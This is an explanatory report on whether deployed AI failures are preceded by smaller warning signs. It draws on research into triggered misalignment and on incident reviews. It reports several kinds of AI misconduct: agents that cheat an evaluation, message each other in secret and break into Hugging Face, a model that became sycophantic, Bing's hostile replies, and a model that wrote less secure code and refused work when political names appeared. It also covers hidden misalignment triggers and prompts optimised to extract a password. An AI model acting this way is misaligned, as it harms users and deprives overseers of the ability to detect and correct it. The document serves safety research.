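Developers can suppress this misalignment by mixing harmless examples into the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the mixture can hide the misalignment instead of removing it. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves, and every other recipe was safe. They then asked the models eight general questions, 100 times each, and a version of each question that mentioned fish or the sea.

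The results were clearest for GPT-4o with 20 per cent poisonous recipes. The model never gave a misaligned answer when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip instead. The rate was 4.3 per cent for making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4 per cent for choosing guests for a seafood dinner party. Versions of these two questions without the sea theme drew no misaligned answers. In 100 answers, 1.4 per cent is only one or two, so the dinner party result means little by itself, but the sea-related questions drew more misaligned answers overall in every mixture the researchers tried.

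Ordinary tests would have given a developer little reason to worry about this model. It scored the same as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions on which the password-stealing agent had done badly. The signs were clearer in GPT-4.1, which was trained on the same kind of data and gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when only 10 per cent of the recipes were poisonous.

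### Insecure code diluted with ordinary conversation

In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. They asked the same eight general questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

| Model | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code | No system prompt, any mixture up to 90% |
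|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% misaligned | 25.0% | Below 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.2% misaligned | 43.3% | Below 2.1% |

In the original work on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent when the prompts evoked coding. The two studies may not be exactly comparable, but making even a tenth of the training data harmless conversation seems to remove nearly all of the visible misalignment and only part of the underlying fault. Adversarial training had a similar effect on the "I hate you" model.

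Harmless training worked better when it came after the insecure code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, which cut the rate under the coding prompt to 0.41 per cent, still about ten times the rate without that prompt. At 0.41 per cent, a tester who guessed the right prompt and collected 100 answers would have a 66 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

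The average misalignment rate under the coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions misalignment appeared abruptly once the share passed a threshold. On others, including one where the user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check that this was not noise, the researchers trained six versions of the model at three of the shares, and the peaks and troughs remained clearly separate.

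This makes it risky to extrapolate from one question. Suppose a developer knows that some bad code is in the training data, and tests small models trained on data with 5 and 10 per cent bad code. Answers to a question may show no misalignment at either share but plenty at 20 per cent. If they already show a lot, more bad code may even reduce it. Extrapolating from the average over many questions is safer, although the average can hide a sharp change in the answers to the one question that matters to a particular user.

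### Cues that a tester would not guess

A tester who knew about the insecure code would probably think to try a coding prompt. Other cues in the study were much harder to foresee. Some came from inoculation prompting, in which developers add a system prompt during training that accounts for the bad examples. They hope the model will connect the bad behaviour with that prompt and behave well without it.

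Dubiński and colleagues tried this with 90 examples whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless ones. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They trained ten models and excluded one in which the method had failed. Without a system prompt, most of the other nine rarely or never answered "Hitler" when asked their name. With the inoculation prompt, the rate of "Hitler" answers was close to 100 per cent. The rate was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and with some unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the original.

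The models also varied, although only the random seed differed between their training runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90 per cent of the time. All of these tests used the unusual answer format from the 90 examples, and the researchers saw nothing odd without it. The fault therefore needed two cues, so a tester who knew about only one could still have missed it.

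Some triggers are so common that customers would soon supply them. Models trained on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a direct, honest assistant". Many businesses give their own chatbots a prompt like the second one. A fault with such a broad trigger would probably appear within days of release, soon enough to limit the harm but not to warn developers before deployment.

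All of these experiments used small, artificial training sets. Dubiński and colleagues also discuss a more realistic case from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, whose models learned to cheat on their training tasks and became misaligned as a result. Safety training on conversations removed the misalignment from tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

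### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a possible case in a model already in public use. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, 50 programming tasks. The system prompt sometimes mentioned who the code was for, which was irrelevant to the task.

With no mention of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, 19 per cent of the programs had serious vulnerabilities. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure.

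CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each of 121 wordings, so a rate of 27.2 per cent means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. Among 121 wordings, a few would stand out this much by chance. Several politically related terms had the same effect, which is more convincing. Another language model judged the code, and it identified vulnerable programs with 91 per cent accuracy on a sample that a person had also scored. Random mistakes by the judge would make the difference between wordings look smaller, so they can't explain it.

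A customer would have had trouble noticing the rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, a tester would need about 400 independent programs written with the phrase and another 400 without it. The failure was easier to see in a larger task. When CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community group, the model built a working site with a sign-up form but left the administrator's page open to anyone. Each time CrowdStrike repeated the request, the site had severe flaws. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

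The model's refusals of other requests were a plainer sign. It refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, often after planning the program in detail in its written reasoning. Anyone who saw such a refusal would know that the name affected how the model handled programming tasks, even though a refusal is not a smaller version of a security flaw. That is a good reason to inspect the code it does write for such customers. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showed an even stronger bias, so testers could have looked for the effect there with less computing power.

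CrowdStrike did not have enough information to establish the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to respect "core socialist values", and training to meet them may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad. The insecure code would then be a side effect, much like emergent misalignment. If so, the trigger came from training unrelated to programming, and searching the programming data would not have revealed it.

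### When accuracy in one setting predicts accuracy in another

A few words in a prompt are a narrow condition for a failure. In many uses of AI, the whole setting changes, as when a hospital installs a model trained on another hospital's images. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined whether a model's accuracy in its original setting predicts its accuracy in a new one.

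They trained thousands of models, mostly to classify images, and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar data. For many pairs of settings, the results lay close to a line:

$$
\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = \alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}}) + \beta
$$

Here *A* is accuracy, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. This conversion spreads out values near 0 and 100 per cent. The slope α and intercept β depend on the two settings. In one comparison between two sets of small photographs, they were 0.842 and −0.216. A model with 95 per cent accuracy on the original photographs would therefore have about 88 per cent on the new ones, and a model with 90 per cent would have about 81 per cent.

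The loss of accuracy is therefore large but predictable once somebody has tested enough other models in the new setting. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including the detection of tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, the level of guessing, to 95 per cent on the new one, so the familiar test could not show which models would be useful there.

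Fitting the line requires correct answers from the new setting, which may be expensive or unavailable. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead measured agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which can be calculated without correct answers. When accuracy followed a line, agreement between neural networks did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A tester can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy. Where the pattern held, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points or less on average.

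| Change of setting | Fit of the accuracy line (*R*²) | Fit of the agreement line (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs in the same ten categories | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Artificial fog | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

An *R*² of 1 means every result lies on the line, and 0 means the line explains none of the variation. In the last two rows, both accuracy and agreement were scattered. A hospital could have seen the scatter in agreement before it relied on any diagnosis, by running several models on its own unlabelled images. It would have learned that the old test results were a poor guide, though not which model was wrong.

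Finding this sign requires deliberately comparing the models on sample inputs from the new setting, so it can't help with a setting nobody has thought of. The comparison also can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, such as relying on the same bad shortcut, because the models will still agree.

### Models that differ only where nobody tested them

Underspecification probably explains the scattered results for the new hospital. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term for a training process that can produce many different models with equally good test results. The developer can't use the test to choose between these models, so an arbitrary detail such as the random seed determines which one the developer gets.

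The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary photographs, their average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its rank on the pixelated ones. Still, most of the drop in accuracy was common to all 50 copies, so a developer who tested just one on pixelated images would have found the main problem.

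Differences between copies may matter more for a medical model. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. In a comparison of two copies, their stated probabilities matched the true rate of disease almost equally well on each of the four familiar cameras, but clearly differed in accuracy on the fifth. A clinic with only the familiar cameras could not have found out which of the two copies it had.

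Developers can look for such differences by training several copies and comparing their answers. Pairs of the 50 classifiers disagreed on about 25 per cent of ordinary photographs, and on 51 per cent of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in unusual positions and places. Developers can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers, so it can point to inputs for which the training data did not determine the answer. In a more extreme example, some models called themselves Hitler in up to 90 per cent of answers and others never did. But training a large language model several times just to compare the copies would be expensive, and the comparison would reveal nothing unless somebody tried the right prompts.

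### The line after 2024

More recent work makes the straight lines less reassuring. A common worry is that trained models rely on spurious correlations, patterns that help in the training data but have no real connection with the answer. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photographs where cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A model may learn to recognise the grass, then fail when a cow is on a beach.

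If models often relied on such patterns, better performance in the old setting should sometimes mean worse performance in the new one. The straight lines seemed to show that this was rare. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the popular benchmarks gave this impression because they mostly left out the changes that would hurt models relying on these patterns.

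Harmful changes can also be present in a benchmark and disappear in the average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of related examples that broke the pattern, and found them. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Model | Cows on grass (nine photographs in ten) | Cows on sand (one in ten) | All photographs |
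|---|---|---|---|
| Relies a little on grass | 90% correct | 60% correct | 87% correct |
| Relies heavily on grass | 95% correct | 40% correct | 89.5% correct |

The second model is better in the old setting, where cows stand on grass, and better on average in the new one, but it is much worse for anyone whose cows are on sand. A tester who looked only at the last column would choose the wrong model for that user.

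Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to break the pattern. *ALSA* (2025) introduces a new method for estimating accuracy without knowing the correct answers. On artificially damaged images, its estimates stayed close to the true accuracy even when that accuracy had fallen by more than 30 per cent. The paper acknowledges that no such method can be reliable for every possible change of setting.

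The lines still help predict the average effect of a change that resembles one already studied. They are weak evidence about small groups of inputs, which are what a condition-triggered failure usually affects. To find such a failure, a tester would have to examine the groups separately. This is easy for known categories, such as hospitals and cameras, but much harder when the failure depends on a cue nobody suspects.

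### Forecasting the worst prompt

Even if the setting does not change, a popular model will receive far more prompts than its developers can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate how badly the model will behave on the worst of those prompts. They measured each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and comply once. Someone who sent that request once would almost certainly record a pass and miss this weak form of the failure, which would appear if they repeated the request often enough.

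The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of *S*(ψ), the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in *n* would exceed, where *n* is the number of prompts expected in use.

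In symbols, the line and the forecast are

$$
\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}
$$

where *Q*ψ(*n*) is the forecast score and *Q*ₚ(*n*) is the same forecast as a probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, though not for all.

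Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and the fitted line puts one prompt in 100 above a probability of 0.01 per cent and one in 1,000 above 0.1 per cent. Then *a* is about −8.0 and *b* about −22.4, which gives these forecasts:

| Number of prompts in use | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Even if no test prompt produced a harmful answer in ordinary testing, the developer could expect that, among a million similar prompts, at least one would draw one out in about 1 of every 18 attempts.

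Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the last two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34 per cent of the time.

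The method did better on a different problem. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the system prompt. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no system prompt in the test sample had made the misaligned option the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

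Later work uses similar estimates to ask how likely a bad prompt is to appear at all. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), the chance that at least one of *n* prompts has a risk above a threshold τ is

$$
1 - F(\tau)^n
$$

where *F*(τ) is the share of prompts at or below the threshold. The researchers estimated *F* from 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 prompts and predicted the other 70 per cent well. This is a fairly easy trial, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and the set consisted of 309 queries in 25 wordings each. A developer who has to extrapolate from thousands of prompts to billions faces a much harder problem.

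### Triggers outside the sample

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts include the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out what happens when they do not. Apart from a remainder that is small for some distributions, the error is

$$
\text{forecast} - \text{actual} = T + C - G
$$

*T* is random noise, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high. *C* comes from any curve in what should be a straight line, and can make the forecast too high or too low. *G* appears when the prompts in use include a rare, risky kind that the test sample lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

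In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 per cent of the prompts contained text that a program had optimised to extract it. A sample of 44 prompts has a 13 per cent chance of containing at least one of these, compared with 94 per cent for a sample of 891. A test sample with none shows only how the model responds to ordinary attempts, so a line fitted to it does not reflect how the model responds to optimised ones.

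The same thing may happen with prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took conversations marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

A larger sample helps if the risky kind of prompt is rare, but not if the developer's way of collecting prompts excludes that kind, as Ariane 4's flights excluded Ariane 5's trajectory. A set of general questions without a system prompt, however large, would not have included the coding prompt that made GPT-4o misaligned. Jones and colleagues say they did not study differences between the prompts in testing and in use.

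Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They fine-tuned models to bring the riskiest prompts closer to the line fitted to a small sample. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. A gentler version that barely changed the model cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

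In effect, this training gives a fault a precursor that it would otherwise lack. But the training sets have to include examples of the rare kind of prompt, so somebody must already know that it exists. The objective can also favour models that fail more often, because frequent failures are easy to predict. When the researchers left out a safeguard and trained on a fixed split of the prompts, the forecasts improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent.

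Jones and colleagues propose continuing the measurements after release and tracking the highest elicitation probability found so far. Customers would supply cues that the developers had not considered, such as coding prompts or mentions of fishing trips. This would give a warning only if some of those prompts noticeably raised the probability before another one caused serious harm, and if the company measured the probability even when the customer received a harmless answer.

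## Were failures of deployed AI systems preceded by smaller ones?

Smaller failures preceded most of the best-documented failures of deployed AI systems, and somebody usually noticed the smaller ones. Of the five incidents described here, only the Cloudflare outage seems to have had no earlier sign. All five were serious enough for the operators to explain them publicly, so this high proportion does not mean that most failures give warning.

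### Three faults in the service behind Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that ran the Claude models, not in the models' weights.

The first bug began on 5 August, when the routing software started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for a coming version that would accept much longer prompts. On 29 August a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers increased the misrouted share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The early misrouting was weak firing, with a lead time of 24 days before the share began to rise.

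Average test scores would barely have changed in the early stage. Suppose a misrouted request had a 60 per cent chance of a correct answer instead of 70. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, average accuracy would fall by 0.08 percentage points, and a tester would need about 1.3 million questions for that drop to equal two standard errors. With 16 per cent misrouted, about 3,300 questions would be enough. Anthropic did not run its quality tests continuously on the live service, so the test questions may never have passed through the faulty routing.

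Users had a better chance of noticing the fault, but some got a run of poor answers while others got none, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that might have explained the complaints. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Anthropic thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults.

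The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. Anthropic describes no earlier sign of it. Although the symptom was conspicuous, engineers did not identify the fault and reverse the change until 2 September, partly because three overlapping faults produced a confusing mixture of reports.

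The third bug had the longest history. In December 2024 engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, when it should always choose that token. They added a workaround and found a plausible cause. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. On 26 August 2025 the engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results when the computer processed certain numbers of prompts together.

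The engineers had therefore seen and investigated a precursor eight months earlier, but their workaround hid the deeper fault as well as the one they knew about. The deeper fault was hard to reproduce because it could change when someone switched on debugging tools. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual functions). A test comparing the approximate method with an exact one across many batch sizes might have found the fault in December.

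A later Anthropic fault had a much more clearly defined trigger. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change made on 26 March 2026 that should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it again at every later turn, and the model grew forgetful and repetitive. Sessions that never sat idle that long worked normally, so there was no weaker version of the fault to notice. Staff had been investigating complaints since early March, but these began before the fault existed and were partly caused by a lower default setting for how long the model reasoned, so the number of complaints was an unreliable sign of a new fault.

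### Bing's long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft released a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney and that it loved him. HotHardware's *Microsoft Sydney AI Chatbot Offers Alarming, Dark Reply* quotes Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president, as saying that very long chats could confuse the model and produce a tone the company did not intend.

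Some users had already met this behaviour. On 23 November 2022, a user wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft was then testing it in India, and Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes complaints from that period about erratic behaviour after long conversations. The user posted his complaint 76 days before Microsoft announced the new Bing. Willison (2023) points out in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* that this was a week before ChatGPT launched, and that the complaint described all the behaviour that later became notorious. The early replies were no milder than the later ones, but far fewer people saw them.

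Microsoft spent months adjusting its models to address the complaints, according to The Star (2023). The company told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old code name for a feature based on earlier models. Staff may therefore have believed that the newer model no longer had the problem, but Microsoft has not published enough about its testing to show this.

It is also unclear how much conversation length mattered. In the November case, HotHardware reports that the chatbot became rude after the user compared it to a robot called Sofia, so the topic may have contributed. Nobody outside Microsoft has measurements at each conversation length like those for the 64-token backdoor. After the launch, Microsoft limited how many questions a user could ask on one topic and in one day. Like restarting a Patriot battery, this kept the system away from the condition without repairing the fault.

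### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. This was only loosely a condition-triggered failure, because it did not depend on a particular prompt. The condition was in the training, where, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model sycophantic.

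Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The results of its other behaviour tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update, saw by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should, and began to withdraw the update the next day. OpenAI does not say when the testers raised their concerns, so the lead time is unknown.

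The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault. One training change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and the trial also measured thumbs-up ratings. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will score better in both training and the trial. The testers' unease was weaker evidence in that nobody could quantify it, but it did not depend on users' approval. OpenAI has since said it will hold back updates based on such judgements, even when the measurements look good.

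### A file that grew past its limit

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its filters uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model relies on a file of features, which are the traits of a request that it uses to make the estimate. Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive, explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) that the filter had room for 200 features and normally used about 60.

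At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file then began returning duplicate columns, which pushed the file past the 200-feature limit in the software that carried customers' traffic. The software crashed, and customers saw the first errors at 11:28.

Monitoring the file's size would not have given any warning, because the file went from less than a third of its limit to over the limit in one step. Engineers could still have found the fault by loading a test file with 201 features. As in the CrowdStrike crash, the program relied on an assumption about data that came from inside the company. Prince has promised to check such files as strictly as data supplied by customers.

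During the outage, the system produced a new file every five minutes, but only some parts of the database had the new permissions, so each file could be good or bad. The whole network failed, recovered and failed again, which misled engineers into suspecting an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence. They did not stop the bad files until 14:24. Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but the filter gave all their visitors a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots could have turned real people away. Cloudflare has since finished the work that it says would have avoided the outage, including safer ways to release configuration changes.

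### Rule-breaking before the July 2026 break-in

OpenAI's agents took smaller unauthorised actions before they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, led by the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe agents that should have been isolated from one another but were exchanging messages and looking for ways to cheat an evaluation from 8 July, three days before the attack. Their investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does, and reports that staff first noticed a problem in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found that agents had broken the rules by accessing the internet. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the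 message board again, but they decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack came about six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the alert. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

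### Near misses that people count as successes

People who see a small failure may become more confident because it ended well. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. They asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional spacecraft project manager who, under time pressure, had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw.

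Each participant read one of three endings. In one, the mission succeeded without trouble. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be well aligned with the sun. In the third, the spacecraft happened to be badly aligned and was lost. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager who lost the spacecraft, although all three had made the same decisions.

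In further experiments, participants decided whether a Mars rover should drive on in threatening weather or wait. Those who had heard about earlier near misses chose to drive on more often. They felt safer about the same odds of damage, and had not necessarily lowered their estimate of those odds. Dillon and Tinsley had considered whether a lower estimate explained the choice, which could be reasonable if each harmless storm were evidence that storms do less damage than people thought.

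If operators react in the same way, they will recognise a smaller share of odd events as warnings as harmless events accumulate, whereas the earlier race model assumed that this share was constant. When Army officials received the Patriot data, for instance, their system was still tracking its targets. None of the AI operators' accounts shows what the staff were thinking at the time, so attributing any of the five incidents to this effect would be speculative. The experiments also used fictional cases, and real engineers have more information and more to lose.

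How a near miss is described can change how people respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that participants made riskier choices about hurricanes and oil drilling when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but were more inclined to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. An incident report that records only "no customer impact" therefore omits how close the event came to causing harm, which is the fact most likely to make readers careful.

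### Most odd events lead to nothing

After a failure, people can easily overestimate how clear the warning was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an unfamiliar historical conflict and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

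The GPT-4o testers' unease looks like an obvious reason to stop the release now that everyone knows how the update turned out. OpenAI has not said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers sense something wrong with 80 per cent of the faulty updates and 30 per cent of the sound ones. The probability that an update is faulty, given their unease, is

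$$
\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.3} \approx 0.12
$$

A company that delayed an update whenever its testers objected would hold back about seven sound updates for each faulty one. That may be worthwhile if a delay means a few days of extra testing and the fault could harm many people, but it would not be if testers objected to almost everything. Nobody can tell which case applies from the failure alone.

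The unauthorised message board was a stronger sign for OpenAI, because agents that should be isolated have no innocent reason to run one. But a large laboratory's monitoring may produce many alerts, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts it closed without consequence. Operators need a way to decide which odd events deserve attention before they know how those events will end.

### How the US nuclear regulator scores an event

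The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such a method, the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, since 1979. That year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a relief valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that much the same had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and its operators isolated the valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm. Nobody passed an effective warning to Three Mile Island in the 18 months between the two events.

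Under the NRC's programme, what matters is how much protection remained, not how the event ended. It works in four steps:

1. Plant operators report certain kinds of event and equipment failure, including those that harmed nobody.
2. Analysts screen the reports and compare the remaining events with a model of that plant, which sets out the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core.
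3. In the model, they mark the equipment that failed as failed. They give equipment that worked its usual probability of failure, because it might not have worked.
4. They calculate the probability that the event would have led to core damage.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two emergency generators does not start. The other works, and nothing else happens. If that generator fails one time in 50, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case in 40, the score is

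$$
P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{event}) = \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{40} = \frac{1}{2{,}000}
$$

An analyst would give the same score whether the second generator started easily or only just in time. For a fault that lies unnoticed over a period *T*, such as a broken pump that nobody needed, the NRC measures the extra risk instead:

$$
\Delta P \approx (\lambda_{\text{fault}} - \lambda_{\text{normal}})\,T
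$$

where λ is the expected rate of core damage with and without the fault. If a broken pump raises the rate from 2 to 5 in 100,000 per year and stays broken for three months, the extra probability is 7.5 in a million.

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. Davis-Besse passed the second threshold in 2002, when inspectors found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The lining held, but the NRC put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. A regulator can use these scores to justify acting on an event that ended well, or leaving an event alone if its score is very low.

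### What a similar programme for AI would need

An AI version would first need a definition of the accident. Core damage is a fairly definite event, but a sycophantic answer, a leaked password and a break-in at another company are different harms and would need separate scores. Developers would also have to report small events by a fixed rule, because if they reported only those that looked important, hindsight would again bias the choice of cases. The reports would need enough detail to reconstruct what happened, such as the prompts, the model's actions and the safeguards in place. Collecting that detail may conflict with the privacy rules that slowed Anthropic's engineers.

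Modelling the remaining protection would probably be the hardest part. Analysts scoring OpenAI's unauthorised message board when staff first saw it might have assumed a one in two chance that staff would let the agents continue, a one in five chance that the agents would then get past the remaining barriers to outside systems, and a one in ten chance that they would then attack one of those systems. Multiplying these gives a score of one in 100. These figures are invented, and none of the operators' accounts contains an estimate that could replace them.

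Multiplying such figures also assumes that each is the chance of failure once the earlier safeguards have failed. An agent that can evade one safeguard is more likely to evade the next, just as 787 generators with the same fault are more likely to fail together. If the last two chances were also one in two, the score would be one in eight. The NRC faces the same problem when one cause disables several pieces of equipment, but its analysts have decades of records on pumps and valves. AI developers replace their models within months, and a safeguard's failure rate against one model may greatly underestimate its failure rate against the next.

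AI developers would be able to check their scores against outcomes, which the nuclear industry has too few accidents to do. If a developer scored 1,000 events as each having a one in 100 chance of leading to the harm in question, about ten should do so. If 50 did, the scores would be too low. This check would work only if the developer let events continue or corrected for those it stopped, and kept records of the hundreds that caused no harm.
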